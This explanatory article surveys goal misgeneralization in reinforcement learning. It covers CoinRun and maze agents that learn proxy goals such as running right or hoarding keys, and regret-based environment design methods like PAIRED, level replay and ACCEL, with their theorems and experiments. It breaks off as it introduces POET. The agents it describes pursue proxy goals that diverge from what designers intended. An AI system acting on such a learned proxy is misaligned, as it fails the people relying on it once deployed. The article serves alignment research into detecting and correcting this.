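# Automated environment generation beyond gridworlds and the search for proxy goals

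## How agents learn proxy goals and how training levels are generated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and occasionally receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now nearly always a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards from one attempt, usually with later rewards reduced slightly by a discount factor. Training adjusts the network to increase the average return. The designer writes the reward function with a goal in mind, but training tests the policy only in the situations the agent meets, and in those situations policies that pursue quite different goals can earn exactly the same return.

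### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test agents on levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for collecting a single coin at the far right. The game builds each level from a random seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin always against the right-hand wall, then moved it to random reachable spots. The agents still avoided the obstacles well, but they mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, so "move right"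 describes what it had learned better than "go to the wall" does.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment, now several years old, to explain the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls collecting the coin the true goal, which is the one the designer wants. It calls running right a proxy goal, which leads to the same behaviour in most training levels.

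The reward function in CoinRun correctly rewarded only collecting coins. A replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), trained on 100,000 levels, but the coin was at the right-hand end in every one. An agent's failure to pursue the coin is easy to miss, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. When the coin was moved, the replication's agent picked it up in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent.

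Proxy goals can be easy to correct once researchers have identified them. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, and the agents' behaviour improved greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar improvement from spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level. A maze version was harder to correct. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner kept relying on the corner until the cheese could lie anywhere in a fairly large region around it. All these fixes require knowing which feature to vary, so someone must first work out what the agent learned instead of the intended goal.

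It is hard to guess which proxy goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger study, with over 100 training pipelines in small mazes, and found that agents usually followed shape rather than colour. They also found that goals learned in an early stage of training persisted into a later, different stage. In another game from Langosco and colleagues, agents were rewarded for opening chests, and keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agents collected all of them, including ones they had no use for. Because it is impractical to list such possibilities in advance, a designer would prefer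 a search that finds the troublesome levels without needing a description of the wrong goal.

### Levels, level spaces and regret

Such a search needs something to search through. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, supplied the definition that later work builds on. They start from the usual mathematical description of a task: a set of states $S$, of actions $A$ and of observations $O$; a transition function $\mathcal{T}$, which gives the probability of each next state; an observation function $\mathcal{I}$, which determines what the agent sees; a reward function $\mathcal{R}$; and a discount factor $\gamma$. To this they add a set $\Theta$ of free parameters, which the designer leaves open and which feed into the transition function. The result is an underspecified partially observable Markov decision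 process, in which the next state $s'$ depends on the open parameters $\theta$ as well as on the current state $s$ and the action $a$:

$$s' \sim \mathcal{T}(s, a, \theta), \qquad \theta \in \Theta$$

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process to a level editor. Choosing one setting $\theta$ from $\Theta$ produces a level, which is one concrete environment. A generator is whatever chooses the setting, from a random number generator to a trained network, and its level space is the set of all levels it can produce. In Dennis and colleagues' definition, the reward function does not depend on $\theta$, so it is the same in every level.

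The mazes have 15 × 15 tiles with a wall round the edge, which leaves 169 free tiles for the agent's starting point, the goal and up to 50 blocks. This allows more than 10<sup>47</sup> mazes. For proxy goals, though, the number of mazes matters less than whether they include distinguishing levels, meaning levels in which pursuing the proxy goal can reduce reward under the true goal. A generator that always puts the goal in the upper right corner also has an enormous level space, but it produces no distinguishing levels for the proxy goal "go to the corner", because going to the corner always takes the agent to the goal.

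The quantity that can pick out distinguishing levels is regret, the reward the best possible policy would get in a level minus what the agent gets. With $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Dennis and colleagues' mazes pay 1 − 0.9 × M/T for reaching the goal at step M out of at most T, and nothing for failing. Take T = 250 and a goal 20 steps away. The best possible return, leaving the discount aside, is 1 − 0.9 × 20/250 = 0.928. Now suppose an agent has learned to walk to the upper right corner and stay there. Its regret depends on where the goal is:

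| Position of the goal | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner, 20 steps away | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0 |
| Somewhere else, 20 steps away | 0.928 | 0 | 0.928 |
| Behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an agent has learned to go to the corner, its regret is high only in levels where the goal is somewhere else. Calculating regret requires only the true reward, so it doesn't depend on knowing that the agent goes to corners.

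An adversary that only minimizes the agent's return ends up proposing impossible levels, from which the agent learns nothing. At first, the maze with the unreachable goal and the one with the moved goal are equally good choices for it, since the agent gets 0 in both. Once the agent learns to reach the moved goal, only the impossible maze still yields 0. Dennis and colleagues observed this in a simulated hopping robot whose joints an adversary could push. They raised the adversary's strength over 300 rounds of training, after which it could make the task impossible and the robot's reward stayed at zero.

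An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing from an impossible level, because the best policy fails there too. The reward formula also favours easy levels. Moving the goal to within five steps raises the best possible return to 0.982, so the regret of an agent that still ignores the goal rises from 0.928 to 0.982. Regret tends to be highest in the simplest levels that the agent cannot yet solve.

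In this contest, the agent tries to make its largest regret over all levels as small as possible, an aim called minimax regret. This differs from making its lowest reward as high as possible, as an example from Dennis and colleagues shows. One policy gets 0 in each of two levels, and another gets 100 in one and −1 in the other. The first policy has the better worst-case reward, but its largest regret is 100, compared with 1 for the second, so minimax regret favours the second. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later proved that an agent close enough to minimax regret cannot lose much by pursuing a proxy goal in any level of the space.

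### Four ways to choose levels

In practice, nobody knows the best possible return in a complex level, so a search uses a score, usually an estimate of regret, to decide which levels to keep. Methods that choose or generate levels based on the agent's performance are called unsupervised environment design. The four methods below appear repeatedly in the literature, though the oldest does not respond to the agent's performance.

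Domain randomization draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) used it to train a network that finds objects on a table. The simulated training images varied so widely in textures, lights, camera position and clutter that the real world might look like one more variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm without having seen a real image of the task. Whether domain randomization helps against proxy goals depends on how often it produces levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. It worked in the experiment that put 2% of coins in random places. If only one level in a million distinguished the goals, an agent with the wrong goal would lose almost no reward on average, and training would do little to correct it. Random draws can also produce mostly unusable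 levels. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), a generator drew tasks and levels independently, and only 2.7% of the combinations were solvable.

PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a neural network, called the adversary, to build levels. The adversary places objects in a maze one at a time, and then two agents play it: the protagonist, which is the agent being trained, and an antagonist allied with the adversary. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the protagonist's average, which estimates regret. An impossible maze earns nothing, since both agents fail. On two difficult human-designed mazes, protagonists succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained with a reward-minimising adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained with domain randomization solved neither maze. PAIRED's weak point is the adversary, which must finish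 a whole level before it receives any feedback, while both agents keep changing. Mediratta and colleagues show it failing in a car-racing game, where the adversary drifted towards ever simpler tracks on which the antagonist happened to do better. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive a plain round track. *SPADE* (2026), in which a language model writes the environments, keeps the underlying idea but replaces the antagonist by comparing an agent that has a hint with the same agent without one.

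Prioritized level replay gives up on building levels and concentrates on remembering good ones. In the original version, by Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, a weighted coin toss before each episode decides between a new random level and an old one. After the episode the level gets a score, the average size of the errors in the agent's own predictions of its return. These errors tend to be large at the edge of the agent's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes does not. The chance of replaying a level is

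$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C$$

where $P_S$ favours levels with high scores, $P_C$ favours levels the agent has not played for a long time, whose scores have gone stale, and $\rho$ sets the balance. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, then switched to scores that approximate regret and made a change that looks perverse. Their agent plays new random levels only to give them a score, and learns from replayed levels alone. It trains on less data and ends up better, which fits their argument that random levels pull a policy away from minimax regret. (Their guarantee holds if training settles into an equilibrium. Nothing guarantees that it does.) In mazes, replay agents overtook PAIRED's well before 250 million steps, even when PAIRED had 3 billion.

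Level replay still depends on chance to produce good levels. ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), edits the levels it has kept. In the maze experiments, it starts from empty rooms. After the agent replays a level, the method makes a handful of random changes, such as adding a block or moving the goal, has the agent try the new level, and keeps it if the estimated regret is high. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so an edited version of a useful level is often useful too. For an agent that runs to the corner, one edit that moves the goal out of the corner is enough to separate the proxy goal from the real one. On mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, much larger than any in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and level replay's agents 25%, while the other methods failed. With a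 two-legged walker on rough terrain, ACCEL reached close to 75% of the best performance, almost three times level replay's result.

### Small worlds

Researchers developed these methods mostly on mazes and other environments that a few numbers can describe, such as 12 control points for a race track or eight parameters for the walker's terrain. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that random sampling finds useful levels in environments this small, and that difficulty in them changes rather smoothly from one level to the next. This no longer holds once a maze has a locked door and a key. In most random mazes the agent can walk round the door, and it must fetch the key first in only a very small share. In their experiments, the replay methods failed as the mazes grew. Scores can also be checked against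 the true regret only in small environments. Of the benchmarks in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), only the grid maze comes with a way to compute it.

A person also chooses the free parameters before any search begins. Jiang and colleagues warn that their methods cannot be expected to help if the resulting levels do not match the situations the agent will face later, and that getting this right can be quite difficult. In CoinRun, the parameter that mattered was the position of the coin. The equivalent for a football match or a piece of software is much harder to identify.

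## What regret-based search achieves in small mazes

In a small maze, researchers know which parameter separates the true goal from the proxy goal, and they can set how often it varies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this control to test directly whether regret-based search corrects proxy goals, and published the results at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2025. Until then, researchers had promoted these methods mainly as a way to learn faster and to cope with unfamiliar levels, but an agent can improve at both while still pursuing the wrong goal.

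### Levels in which two goals come apart

Take one level and all the policies that do as well as possible there under the proxy goal. If every one of them also does as well as possible under the true goal, the level is non-distinguishing, and training in it can never count against the proxy. If at least one of them falls short under the true goal by more than some amount $C$, the level is $C$-distinguishing. With $V^{R}$ for the return under the true goal and $V^{\tilde R}$ for the return under the proxy goal, this means that some policy $\pi$ satisfies both

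$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C$$

Suppose a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the proxy goal is to go to the top left corner. Only levels with the cheese outside that corner can distinguish the two goals.

The words "at least one" matter when walls seal off the corner or the cheese. If only the corner is sealed off, no policy can reach it, so all policies are equally good under the proxy goal. These include policies that ignore the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing. If the cheese is sealed off, every policy gets no reward under the true goal, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese lies.

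The danger comes from a shift between training and deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a setting in which a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is an $\alpha$ close to 0 with a $\beta$ close to 1, because the agent then almost never loses reward by following the proxy during training but almost always does at deployment.

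### Why averages miss the proxy and worst cases do not

Ordinary reinforcement learning never quite reaches the highest possible average return over the training levels, so in the theory a policy is acceptable if its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. All returns lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem is that, under these assumptions, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly at deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ there under the true goal.

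The proof constructs such a policy. The policy does as well as possible under the proxy in every level, and in each distinguishing level it picks one of the proxy-following behaviours that lose more than $C$. By definition, it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. It can lose at most 1 in a distinguishing level, because returns never exceed 1, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. At deployment, it loses more than $C$ in each of a share $\beta$ of the levels.

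Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerated shortfall is 0.02, and $C$ is 0.8. At deployment, every level is distinguishing, so $\beta$ is 1.

| Quantity | Loss of the proxy-following policy | Tolerated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average over training levels | more than 0.008, at most 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Largest loss in any single level | more than 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Average at deployment | more than 0.8 | none set |

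The policy easily passes when judged by its average score. To exclude it, ordinary training would have to get within 0.008 of a perfect average, or within 0.000008 if only one level in 100,000 were distinguishing.

By the largest loss, it fails at once, and this is the idea of the second theorem. It concerns policies whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable. Any such policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on every deployment distribution drawn from the same level space. The argument has two steps. The agent's average regret at deployment cannot exceed its largest regret over all distributions of levels, because the deployment distribution is one of them. And the smallest achievable largest regret is zero. The theory assumes that the agent sees the whole level, so one policy can go to the corner in one maze and to the middle in another,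 and be optimal in both. With $G$ for regret and $\Lambda$ for a distribution of levels,

$$G(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \;\le\; \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \;\le\; 0 + \varepsilon$$

The share $\alpha$ no longer matters, because a single distinguishing level in the space is enough to rule out the proxy-following policy, however rarely random sampling would produce that level.

That is a strong result, but it follows almost directly from the definition of minimax regret. The hard part is the maximization, which requires a person or program to find the level where the agent does worst. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also work out what happens if the search is imperfect. If it always finds levels whose regret is within $\delta$ of the worst, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \delta$. In the example, a search that overlooks every distinguishing level falls short of the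 worst regret by more than 0.8, and the guarantee then allows the loss it was meant to prevent.

The first theorem shows that ordinary training may allow a proxy-following policy, but it does not predict that training will produce one. That depends on what is easy for a neural network to learn, which the theory leaves out.

Conversely, a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every possible deployment distribution must have a largest regret of at most $\varepsilon$. Another training method might happen to find such a policy, but any policy with a higher largest regret will fall more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best on at least one distribution.

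### Three tasks for a mouse

The same team built three maze tasks on a grid of 15 × 15 tiles, including the outer wall. Each inner tile has a 25% chance of being a wall, and an attempt lasts at most 128 steps. The tasks derive from those in which Langosco and colleagues first showed goal misgeneralization.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
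| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese placed at random |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, which uses up keys | Collect keys for their own sake | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Cheese on a Dish, nothing would otherwise make the dish more attractive than the cheese, so the designers biased the agent's observations toward the dish. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, six of which show the dish's position and only one the cheese's. In Keys and Chests, the classification is approximate. A mouse that seeks keys behaves almost correctly when keys are scarce but wastes time on detours when they are plentiful.

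The share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 included for comparison. Domain randomization trained on levels drawn directly from this distribution. Level replay also drew from it, but trained only on stored levels with high estimated regret. ACCEL also made 12 random edits to each level it had just replayed. In the main experiments, these edits could change the walls, the mouse's starting point or the position of a key or chest, but could not move the cheese or dish or change the number of keys and chests. ACCEL could therefore make more distinguishing levels from those it already had, but could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one.

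Both search methods need a score for each level, and the team tried two. The one that takes less computation is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level minus its current average return there. The exact score replaces the highest achieved return with the highest possible return, which a program computes by solving the level. For the cheese tasks, the program finds the length $d$ of the shortest path, and the best return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. Nobody could compute the best possible return for a football match this way, so the exact score is used here as a substitute for a better estimator than the field now has.

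All methods trained the agent for the same number of steps, 200 million in the cheese tasks and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The search methods took roughly twice as long, about 80 minutes instead of 40 for a cheese task on one graphics processor, because they also try out levels that the agent does not train on.

### Where each method breaks down

Agents were tested on a batch of 256 distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, agents trained with domain randomization passed only when about 10% of their training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. Agents trained below the thresholds in these three mazes still did well in the usual levels and scored highly under the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones, so their failure was not simply due to a lack of skill.

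Regret-based search lowered the thresholds. In Cheese in the Corner, every search method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded well below that. Level replay with the score that takes less compute was the least robust method overall. ACCEL with the exact score succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share, down to one level in 100,000.

With 256 new levels per round of training, a run of 200 million steps draws about 1.6 million levels. At the lowest share of distinguishing levels, only about 16 of those are distinguishing. Under domain randomization, the agent plays each of the 16 briefly and moves on, whereas a search can keep returning to them. In nearly every configuration, the search trained the agent on distinguishing levels far more often than their share of the underlying mixture.

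Longer training helps domain randomization, but not enough to catch up with most search methods. In Cheese on a Dish with one distinguishing level in a thousand, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theory, since longer training shrinks the tolerated shortfall. With rarer distinguishing levels, longer training helped less, and after 1.5 billion steps domain randomization still performed worse than most search methods did after 200 million.

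A conspicuous proxy also hurts domain randomization more than it hurts search. When the dish appeared in one grid instead of six, all the methods were somewhat robust, even at small shares. Each extra grid made domain randomization worse, while the search picked out distinguishing levels at about the same rate. That makes sense, because regret depends on what the agent loses in a level, regardless of what made the wrong object attractive.

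An agent that does well in this test can still fail when the cheese is in certain positions. For one agent from each configuration in Cheese in the Corner, the team kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Better methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels in training led to fewer failures, but agents still did poorly at some positions for no obvious reason. In a variation, the distinguishing levels in training put the cheese only in a limited region around the corner, while the test put it anywhere. Search still helped in some cases, although the second theorem gives no guarantee for levels outside the training space.

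The most instructive failure came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse with estimated regret than plain domain randomization. The estimate subtracts the mouse's average return from its highest return so far. A level with ten keys and three chests offers few chests to stumble upon, so a half-trained mouse seldom has a lucky attempt that raises its highest return. Suppose three chests are within reach, the mouse has never opened more than one, and it opens one on average. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0. The search therefore discards a level that would have taught the mouse to stop hoarding keys. ACCEL suffers more from this than level replay does, apparently because it fills its store with edited copies of levels whose regret was misestimated. ACCEL succeeded on the same task when it used exact regret. Mead and colleagues likewise blame current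 regret estimates for missing challenging levels as environments grow.

If the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels, neither level replay nor the standard version of ACCEL has any to amplify, so the team tried other kinds of edits. In one variant, the last of the 12 edits redrew the cheese's position from the original mixture, which nearly always put it back in the corner. This variant could create distinguishing levels, but it also made most of the distinguishing levels it edited non-distinguishing, and it did worse than the standard version. In another variant, the last edit moved the cheese to a random tile. The store then filled with distinguishing levels even when the training distribution contained none, and the agents learned the true goal.

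Of the maze results, this comes closest to discovering a proxy goal without prior knowledge of it, but the experimenters supplied some of that knowledge through their choice of edits. Anyone might include an edit that moves the cheese at random. The corresponding edit in Keys and Chests chooses with equal probability between "few keys, many chests" and "many keys, few chests", and only someone who already suspects hoarding would write it. The search no longer requires the proxy goal to be specified, but whoever designs the edits may still need some idea of it.

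Searching for the lowest return instead of the highest regret failed altogether. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes this search stored, compared with about 18% of the levels it mostly drew from. The agents did not even become competent in the usual levels.

### Four conditions for exposing a proxy goal

The second theorem applies to a physics simulator or a set of programming tasks as much as to a maze, if its assumptions hold there. The assumptions amount to four conditions, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

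*Coverage* means that the level space contains the distinguishing levels. The theorem covers only deployment distributions over the same space that the search explores. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the search has found them, but not that anybody knows the proxy goal. They expect simulators and learned world models to make very wide level spaces available. If no distinguishing level is accessible before deployment, they suggest a different approach, such as an agent that asks an expert for help when a situation looks unfamiliar.

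*Search* means that the score picks out the distinguishing levels from all the others. The imperfect-search version of the theorem quantifies the effect of falling short of this condition. In Keys and Chests, only this condition failed, because the estimate of the score was wrong. The distinguishing levels were in the space, the reward was correct, and the success of the exact score proves that the agent could learn the task.

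The *reward* condition is that the reward function rewards the true goal in distinguishing levels. The mazes meet it automatically because a few lines of code check whether the mouse is on the cheese. The paper concedes that in practice a reward function may be wrong in exactly these levels, which would be worse than missing a level. If a faulty function rewarded reaching the corner even after the cheese had moved, an agent that went to the corner would have no regret, and one that went to the cheese would have a lot. The search would then collect levels that train the agent out of the right goal.

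*Learning* means that the agent can do well in all the distinguishing levels at once. This depends partly on whether any policy could do so, which in turn depends on whether the agent can see the whole level. The proof of the second theorem used a policy that behaves differently in every level. If two levels look identical to the agent but call for opposite actions, no such policy exists, and some regret is unavoidable.

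Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to this case at a cost. Let $g$ be the smallest achievable largest regret over the whole level space, minus the smallest achievable regret on the deployment distribution:

$$g = \min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) - \min_{\pi} G(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})$$

The guaranteed loss then rises from at most $\varepsilon$ to at most $\varepsilon + g$.

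*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how large $g$ can be. Its level space mixes ordinary mazes with two T-shaped ones. In a T-maze the agent must turn left or right without seeing which side holds the goal, and gets 1 for the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing yields 0 on average, so the regret is 1, and training cannot reduce it. The ordinary mazes give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so regret there never exceeds 0.9. A perfect regret-maximising search therefore ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never chooses an ordinary maze.

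For an agent that will be deployed only in the ordinary mazes, $g$ in the formula is 1, because a good policy could have zero regret there. The theorem then allows a loss of 1, which is more than the 0.9 the agent could lose at most. An agent that follows a proxy goal in every ordinary maze and gets no reward in any of them still counts as a minimax regret policy. This gap matters because robots and football players seldom see everything relevant.

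Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation and propose a procedure to address it. The procedure holds the agent's behaviour fixed in the situations that arise in the highest-regret levels, sets those levels aside, and minimises the largest regret over the rest. It then repeats these steps on the remaining levels. They prove that each round keeps the original guarantee and never raises the largest regret among the remaining levels. Their trial algorithm did much better than standard regret-based methods where irreducible regret was high. Strictly, the procedure ends only when it has sampled every level, which they acknowledge is infeasible.

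Even when a level is solvable and the search keeps choosing it, the network may have lost some of its capacity to learn from it. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, observed signs of this in physics puzzles made of shapes, joints and thrusters. In the most complex puzzles, level replay kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely solved. Meanwhile, the network's weights grew, its internal representations became less varied, and its predictions no longer reliably ranked good outcomes above bad ones.

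These symptoms could result from poor performance rather than cause it. Obando-Ceron and colleagues therefore changed only the learner, capping the size of the weights and altering how the network predicts returns. Agents solved more levels with the same rule for choosing levels and the same amount of experience. Failures can therefore come from the learner rather than the search, even when the search's score looks suspicious.

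### What an agent keeps from earlier training

A search also operates on an agent that has already learned something, so the proxy goal may be well established by the time the search finds the first distinguishing level. Brown and Young studied how goals build up over successive stages of training, without any level search. They used mazes of 8 × 8 tiles, which the agent sees as a picture. Each maze contained a goal object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring).

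The experiment began with 12 agents, each trained on one object. Copies of every agent were then trained on each of eight red or black objects, adding 96 agents for a total of 108. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The agents then had to choose between two objects in a maze, with 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some objects had colours or shapes that had never served as a goal.

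The agents had orderly preferences among objects they were never rewarded for choosing between, though nothing in their training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the object pairs. The scores then correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. (This average covers a larger set of about 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.) So an agent outside its training levels still pursues something fairly consistently, which makes a proxy goal dangerous but also possible to detect by testing.

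The preference for shape over colour varied with the particular shape and colour. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least influential. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things to diamonds. The general preference for shape probably reflects the kind of image-processing network used in these experiments.

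Agents continued to value individual features of their earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. When the two goals shared a color, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, the agent came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross from the start.

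Brown and Young explain both effects with a small model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum over its features. Training on an object raises the values of that object's features until their sum reaches a target, and leaves the other features roughly alone. A stripped-down version makes the arithmetic easy. Let all values start at 0, let the target be 1, and let every feature learn at the same speed:

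| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the red cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red. The agent has only 0.5 left to learn, which red and cross share equally. The diamond keeps its 0.5, because nothing in the second stage lowers it. In this simplified version, the agent would value a red diamond (1.25) above the red cross (1.0) it was most recently rewarded for. The full model also fits how quickly the agent learns each feature, and the agent learns the cross much faster than the diamond, so the real values differ.

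An agent's history clearly matters, but in this setting what it has trained on matters far more than the order of the stages. Brown and Young compared versions of the model by the average gap between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better. The gap was 0.151 for the full model, 0.153 for a version that ignored the order, 0.204 for a version that used only the last stage, and 0.368 for random guessing. These results come from one training run per agent, one network design, and at most two stages.

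This gives some reason to worry about a curriculum that begins with easy levels, as ACCEL's does. If the cheese is on the dish in all the early levels, the mouse can learn the proxy goal of going to the dish before it sees the first distinguishing level. The shared-feature result also suggests that the mouse has little left to learn about cheese as long as the dish still leads to the reward most of the time.

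But the comparison is less discouraging than it looks, because the second stage of the 108 agents' training never penalised the first goal. The maze contained no diamond, so an agent that still valued diamonds lost no reward. A distinguishing level does penalise the old goal. In Brown and Young's model, too, training with a second object in view lowers the value of that object's features. And in the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, search produced correctly behaving agents even when nearly all newly drawn levels favoured the proxy. Their test scores come from the end of training, however, so they don't show whether those agents learned the proxy first and dropped it later, or never learned it.

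Other studies also suggest that starting with easy material isn't always harmful. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), people had to learn a rule and its exceptions. When the simple material came first, participants who were using only the rule moved on to the full strategy in the next block of trials 39.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% when the material came in no particular order. None of the 13 participants who started with the complex material made this step. Network size may also matter. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), which tested language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, reports that early training interferes more with later learning in small models than in large ones. Brown and Young's network has 4.8 million parameters, so their results may exaggerate how persistent early goals are.

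The effect of an easy level also depends on whether it separates the intended goal from the proxy, and many do. An empty room with the cheese in the middle is about as simple as a maze can be, yet a mouse that walks to the corner gets no reward there. A search that begins with such rooms corrects the proxy before the mouse has firmly learned it. In Keys and Chests, by contrast, hoarding keys barely reduces reward until keys outnumber chests, so a curriculum that begins with one key and one chest rewards the mouse for picking up every key it sees.

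## POET: evolving obstacle courses and walking robots together

In the mouse mazes, the experimenters decided in advance that the cheese could move. A richer generator might also vary things that nobody thought to list. The first large attempt to build one came before the regret-based methods and had a different purpose. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, wanted a program that would keep inventing and solving harder problems with no final goal, much as natural evolution has done. Researchers call such a process open-ended. POET evolves obstacle courses and the agents that walk across them at the same time. This is a form of co-evolution, which Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, define as a process in which at least two parts adapt and keep reshaping each other's further development.

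### The robot and its courses

The robot is a simulated two-legged figure seen from the side. At each time step its neural network receives 24 numbers, ten of them distances to the terrain and the rest about its own body, and sets four motors in the hips and knees. The robot has 2,000 time steps to walk from the left end of the course to the right. Its reward at each step is

$$r = \begin{cases} -100 & \text{if the robot falls} \\ 130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta\text{hull angle} - 0.00035 \times \text{torque} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

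where $\Delta x$ is the distance it moves forward. The two smaller terms encourage a straight body and economical use of the motors. A fall ends the attempt. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the robot reaches the far end with a return of at least 230, which takes a reasonably efficient walker.

Each course is a level, and five features describe it:

| Feature | Value when it first appears | Change per mutation | Maximum |
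|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness of the ground | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

Each course has a lower and an upper limit for stumps, gaps and step heights, and the program draws each obstacle's size at random between them. The course also stores its random seed, so its terrain can be reproduced.

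### One round of the loop

POET starts with one flat course and an agent with random weights. It then maintains a population of courses, up to 20 in the main experiment, each with its own agent.

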